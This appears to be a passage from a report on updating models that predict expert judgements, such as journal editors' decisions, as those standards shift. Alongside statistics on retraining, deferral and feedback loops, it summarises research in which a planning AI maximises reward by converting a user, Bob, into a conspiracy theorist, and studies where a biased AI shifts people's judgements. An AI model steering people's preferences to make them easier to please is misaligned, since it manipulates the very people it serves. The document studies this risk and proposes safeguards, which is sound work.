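When half the users had reversed their preferences, updating the model gained 6 points and selective forgetting gained another 2.5. Selective forgetting added only 0.2 points both when a quarter of users had reversed and when preferences changed gradually. When nobody had changed, the full method scored 0.681, slightly below the 0.684 for ordinary updates.

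When half the users' preferences were reversed, sliding windows scored between 0.544 and 0.560, hardly better than random choice. The longest window held 1,000 ratings, fewer than one per user, so it probably discarded most of what the system had learned about users whose preferences hadn't changed.

The simulation doesn't show whether the method can keep a person's unchanged criteria while updating the rest, because every user who changed reversed all their preferences. The method's advantage appeared only after several passes through the same ratings. After one pass with half the users reversed, it was only 0.4 points ahead of ordinary updates, a difference that could easily be chance.

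A journal with enough answers from each editor could follow the same principle by correcting predictions only for editors whose recent choices the old model gets wrong. Fine-tuning a language model only on new choices is riskier because the model may get worse at topics those choices don't cover. Mixing in old choices reduces this risk, but the developer should leave out any that clearly conflict with the new standards.

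### Noisy answers and unrepresentative experts

A flexible correction can also fit the noise in a small set of answers. *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) adapted a shared model of taste in retouched portraits to six test users. The tests involved no change over time. Without limits on each user's correction, learning from 50 rankings per user lowered accuracy from 72.83% to 71.85%. Limiting the size of the correction and scaling it down for small samples instead raised accuracy slightly, to 72.94%.

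A simple way to scale a correction is to multiply it by

m² / (m² + e²)

where m is the typical size of a real change and e is the standard error of the estimate. If weights typically move by 0.5, an estimate with a standard error of 1.15 keeps only 16% of its size, while one with a standard error of 0.2 keeps 86%.

Even many decisions can give a poor estimate of the board's average bar if they come from too few editors. Suppose individual editors' bars vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error for the whole board then rises from 0.2 to √(0.04 + 0.25/k), where k is the number of editors who share the 100 decisions. With five editors it is 0.30, and with twenty it is 0.23. If the same five editors answered thousands of questions, it would still be 0.22. It's therefore better to ask twenty editors for five decisions each than five editors for twenty each.

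The formula assumes that the developer picks the editors at random. If only the newest editors reply, and they share a preference for novelty, collecting more of their answers will make the model less accurate about the board's preferences. The developer should check whether the editors who replied made the same kinds of decisions in the past as those who didn't, and give more weight to answers from editors who handle more papers.

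### Which cases to leave to people

While the developer collects new answers, the model can handle the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to editors, which is called deferral. Gong's trained models were correct about 95% of the time on their most confident tenth of pitches, but such a figure is unreliable after the standards have changed.

Suppose the model accepts items with a chance of acceptance above 90%, rejects those below 10%, and defers the rest to editors. The editors then become stricter, which lowers each item's log-odds of acceptance by 0.92. An item that the model puts at 90% now has a 78% chance, so the risk of wrongly accepting it has risen from 10% to 22%. An item that the model puts at 10% now has a 4% chance, so rejections are safer than they seem. To restore the original error rates, editors should see every item that the old model puts between 22% and 96%.

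Once the developer has estimated the shift, subtracting it from every log-odds has the same effect. If the criterion weights have changed, no single shift will work, because some confident acceptances will be much worse than others. In *PEARL*, the model without updates was overconfident after half the users had reversed their preferences. It still predicted ratings of mostly 0.9 to 1.0 for the answers it chose, but the actual ratings averaged about 0.55.

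If the model defers only uncertain cases to editors, the developer won't learn about its mistakes on confident ones, so editors should also judge a random sample of those. If the model's average confidence on 50 sampled cases is 95%, and that confidence is accurate, it should make two or three mistakes. It would make seven or more only about 1% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to suspend automatic decisions.

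### When to retrain fully

Full retraining is expensive and needs many new decisions, so the developer should try the smaller repairs first. Resetting too much can also lose useful information. One of the simpler methods in *PEARL* discarded all its certainty whenever the average error passed a threshold. When half the users' preferences were reversed, it scored 0.621, compared with 0.641 for selective forgetting.

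A drop in pairwise accuracy on fresh comparisons is the best trigger for retraining, because a change in how strict experts are doesn't affect it. The developer should measure this accuracy after refitting the criterion weights, using comparisons left out of the refit. If the refit restores accuracy, the old features still describe what experts care about. If it doesn't, experts may be using a criterion that the features don't capture, or judging an old one differently. Retraining should then use new inputs as well as new decisions.

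Twenty editors could supply 400 comparisons by judging 20 pairs each. If the model's accuracy at launch was 80% on 1,000 pairs, the difference between its launch accuracy and its new accuracy has a standard error of 2.4 points. A fall of 5 points or more would happen by chance in about 2% of checks, so three years of quarterly checks would carry roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for a second batch to confirm a fall prevents most false alarms. Some pairs should appear twice to check whether the experts have just become less consistent.

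The rule is to retrain the model fully if refitting the criterion weights still leaves pairwise accuracy at least 5 percentage points below its launch value in two successive batches of 400 comparisons. Each batch should match the launch comparisons in difficulty and in the number of pairs on which the criteria conflict.

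## Choosing which period's standards the model should follow

A model that developers keep refitting to new decisions follows the experts' latest preferences, which are often better than the old ones. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, recall that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, as "too removed from reality". Physicists now regard the paper as a landmark. A model that had learned the journal's old standards would probably have rejected it too.

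But sometimes the old judgement was better. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sad. Participants called 49.9% of the groups sad at first, but 61.4% by the end of 300 rounds with a biased AI. A model fitted to their latest answers would learn the bias. The participants were not experts, but we can tell that their later judgements were worse because the task had a right answer, which editorial decisions seldom have.

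### Four possible targets

The standards that experts applied when the record was made are the easiest target, because the record documents them directly and a developer can test the model on choices held out of training. They are also the right target for a historian who wants to know how editors in 2015 would have judged a paper. But authors submit to today's editors, and a model with this target repeats mistakes that the field has since corrected.

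The case for current standards is stronger when the model screens real submissions, because the current editors are responsible for what the journal publishes. Giving older choices less weight implicitly makes current standards the target. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the latest change was good, when the editors may have followed a fashion or just been tired.

A developer could instead aim for what experts would choose after reflection, which should remove some of these accidents. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings to 71 conversations. Their trust in the answers changed, mostly downwards. This is weak evidence that people's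 considered views differ from their first ones, because the study used six kinds of rating and the result for trust was only just significant. Participants also said they had checked other sources or gone back over their options, so new information may have mattered more than reflection.

Reflection is also a problem when the judgement is tacit, because putting a holistic judgement into words can make it worse, according to earlier research that Gong and colleagues cite. An editor who has to justify her choice may fall back on whatever is easiest to explain.

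Of these targets, only later evidence can show that the experts were wrong, not just that they changed their minds. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* points to failed replications of peer-reviewed papers from reputable biomedical, psychological and social-science journals. If papers with a certain design keep failing, a developer has good reason to score that design lower even if editors still like it.

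But this evidence takes years to arrive, and it is lopsided. A failed replication exposes a paper that editors should have rejected, but a good idea that nobody funded or published may never be tested. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects they fail to get funded. Replication also tests whether a finding is true, not whether the question was worth asking.

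Current standards are the sensible default for a screening model, corrected where later evidence has revealed a specific error. Asking editors to reflect on every case would take too much work, but reflection can settle disputed cases. The developer can show editors a pair on which their old and new choices differ and ask which choice they stand by.

### When the system can change what people want

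Current standards are a less reliable target if the model can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. In the ordinary version, each action takes the system from its current state to a new one and earns a reward, and the goal is to maximise total reward.

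Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as s:

P(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The total reward now depends on which θ is used to calculate it. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best under every θ the person could reach.

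In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would score this at −100 now, but at +100 once he is converted. If doing nothing scores 0 and each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have.

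| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people early so that they are easier to please later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, which leaves even more room for influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold people to old preferences, and can still change them along the way |
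| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on helping people do better than they would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
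| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set, and pursuing it can still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | Requires all of them to rate the system at least as good as inaction, so inaction may be the only option |

Initial reward can lead a system to change a person's preferences, even though a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry, which changes what he wants.

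The same objective can also lock in people's existing preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will say he wants more conspiracy theories each time he is asked.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also involve systems that plan ahead, whereas training a taste model on a fixed record doesn't reward it for changing an editor's mind. Such a reward could arise if the developer released several versions and kept the one that editors overruled least. Editors might overrule a version less often because it predicted their judgments well or because it changed those judgments to match its predictions.

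### Real changes of mind and tired ones

Whether influence is bad depends on more than the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's case can seem welcome if we change the story but keep every number the same. For example, a statistics course might shift an editor's criterion weights by exactly as much as a year of looking at a model's scores.

Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow legitimate changes in preferences, such as those from experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those from fatigue. In their kidney study, some people kept weighing many features and contradicting themselves. Their views may still have been forming, in which case the right response would be to show them more cases and wait. Or they may have preferred to take each case on its merits, in which case a model could follow their current preferences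 and point out the inconsistencies to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right.

That is true of choices made under the same conditions. Suppose an editor who used to give rigour twice the weight of novelty starts to ignore rigour towards the end of a long batch. Tiredness and a change of mind would lead to the same choices, so a thousand more choices from the end of long batches wouldn't show which was the cause. Asking her about similar pairs the next morning would help, because a return to the old weights would mean she had been tired.

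If they don't return, tiredness wasn't the cause, but the change may still be arbitrary, since the effects of a fashion or a model's scores would also last beyond a night's sleep. The journal then has to ask her why her standards changed. She can't state her whole rule, but the journal only needs to know what changed. If she says that a method turned out to give false results, for example, others can check that reason. The journal should ask only after she has chosen, so that the question doesn't affect her judgement.

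### How a model learns from its own decisions

Gong and colleagues propose combining deferral with periodic retraining. Each is reasonable, but together they can teach the model its own past taste.

Suppose the old record shows that editors accepted 10% of interview-based papers. The editors have since come to value this work and would now accept 50% of these papers. The journal receives 100 such papers.

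1. The model is confident that editors would reject 90 of them, and it rejects these without anyone reading them.
2. The other ten go to editors, who accept five.
3. The journal's record now shows five acceptances out of 100, and nothing in it marks which rejections came from the model.
4. Retraining on this record lowers the model's estimate of the acceptance rate from 10% to 5%, although the editors' real rate is 50%.

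If the retrained model rejects 95 of the next 100 interview-based papers, and the papers the editors read are typical of the rest, the record will show only two or three acceptances. The new record is further from the editors' taste than the old one, because the model treated a high chance of rejection as a certainty. Retraining more often would speed this up. Authors may also notice and stop sending interview-based papers, which would remove the remaining evidence.

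Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect when they trained their AI. Fifty people each judged 100 groups of faces, and overall they called 53% of the groups sad. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as sad. The network exaggerated the tilt because the answers were noisy. When the experimenters trained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they used random labels with the same tilt, it classified every group as sad, because there was nothing else to learn and always giving the more common answer was the best it could do. Editors' decisions are noisy too, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

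The loop also includes the people who use the model. In each round of the main experiment, new participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. They changed it 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 11% when another person disagreed. The rise from 49.9% to 61.4% was in their first answers, before they saw the AI's answer for that group of faces, so they had absorbed the bias and weren't just deferring to the AI. Participants who worked with other people showed no such drift.

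Both the AI's answers and the belief that answers came from an AI contributed. Participants who thought that the AI was a person ended at 55.3%, and those who thought that other people's answers came from an AI ended at 54.6%. In another experiment, where people estimated the movement of dots, they believed that a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

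So influence from a model can improve judgement. Editors may also be harder to sway than these participants, because they have more expertise and more time than the half-second for which each group of faces appeared. But the participants could see the faces or dots for themselves, whereas an editor can't look up the right answer to find out whether a model has improved her taste.

### A share of decisions without the model

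The best safeguard is to extend the random check on confident predictions to all submissions. Before the model screens anything, the journal draws a random share, perhaps one in ten, and sends them to editors who don't see the model's scores. The developer then retrains the model on these decisions and the record from before the model came into use, leaving out automatic decisions and any that editors made after seeing a score.

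Even a small share can reveal a large error. A one-in-ten sample of 100 interview-based papers contains ten, and the editors accept about five of them. If the real acceptance rate were still 10%, they would accept five or more only about once in 600 tries. The journal can draw a larger share of rarer kinds of paper and give each of those decisions less weight to compensate. A paper with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two papers, and one with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

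Hiding a paper's score from the editor may not be enough, because Glickman and Sharot's participants carried the AI's bias over to cases where they had not yet seen its answer. Some editors should therefore work without the model for several months. If the journal chooses these editors at random, the difference between the two groups' decisions on the same papers estimates the model's influence. The decisions of the group without the model are also the best available estimate of how the journal's taste would have developed on its own, which is the standard in Carroll's natural shifts objective. The estimate is imperfect because editors talk to each other and read a journal that the model helped to select.

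### Do these models favour conventional work?

If a record favours safe work, a feedback loop would strengthen that preference. Gong and colleagues warn that a model may inherit such a preference. They cite *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, on how science allocates resources, and the paper by Teplitskiy and colleagues. But Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journals accepted novel papers more often.

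Their data included rejected manuscripts, which most earlier research on journals lacked. They studied 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 physics journals. To measure novelty, they looked at which journals each paper cited together and how unusual each pairing was compared with random citation. A paper's novelty score comes from its most unusual pairings and its conventionality score from its typical ones, so a paper can score high on both.

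Journals accepted 32% of these papers on average. After adjustment for other features of the papers, the most novel fifth was accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. *Cell* was an exception and accepted conventional papers less often. Reviewers as a whole showed little preference either way on novelty, so most of the advantage for novel papers came from editors. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points.

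The study suggests that new combinations do best at most of these journals when the rest of the paper is familiar, but it does not support the broader claim that the journals are biased against novelty. Papers that cited an unusually wide range of journals also did worse.

Even this is uncertain because many rejected papers are missing from the data. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they had to leave out rejected papers they couldn't trace to a later publication. That removed about half of *Cell*'s rejections, and the physics analysis covers only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If the most novel rejected papers were also the least likely to be published elsewhere, the real advantage of novelty is smaller than 5.9 points and could even be a disadvantage. Results were similar for 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts whose original versions were available, but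 those had all been published too.

The case for a bias is stronger in funding. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that many studies of grant competitions found a preference for conservative projects. In one, biomedical scientists with very novel ideas were less likely to win seed grants than those with moderately novel ideas and similar track records. A theory by Gross and Bergstrom explains how unbiased reviewers could still treat grants and papers differently. An idea is surprising only if reviewers doubt it at first. Researchers submitting a paper can overcome that doubt with results, which they don't yet have when they apply for a grant.

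This matters for Gong's models because they evaluate pitches without results, as a grant panel would, but are trained on journal decisions made with the results available. The novel ideas in their training data are the ones that worked well enough to publish. Such a model could overrate novelty in untested ideas, the opposite of the bias Gong and colleagues warn about. It could also underrate novelty if social-science journals are more conservative than the biology and physics journals that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied.

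To check whether the model penalizes novelty more than the journals did, developers can score the novelty of published papers from their reference lists and see whether the model gives lower scores to the more novel papers within the same tier. For unpublished ideas, they can use the random share judged without the model, as long as some of the editors who judge it see only the pitch.
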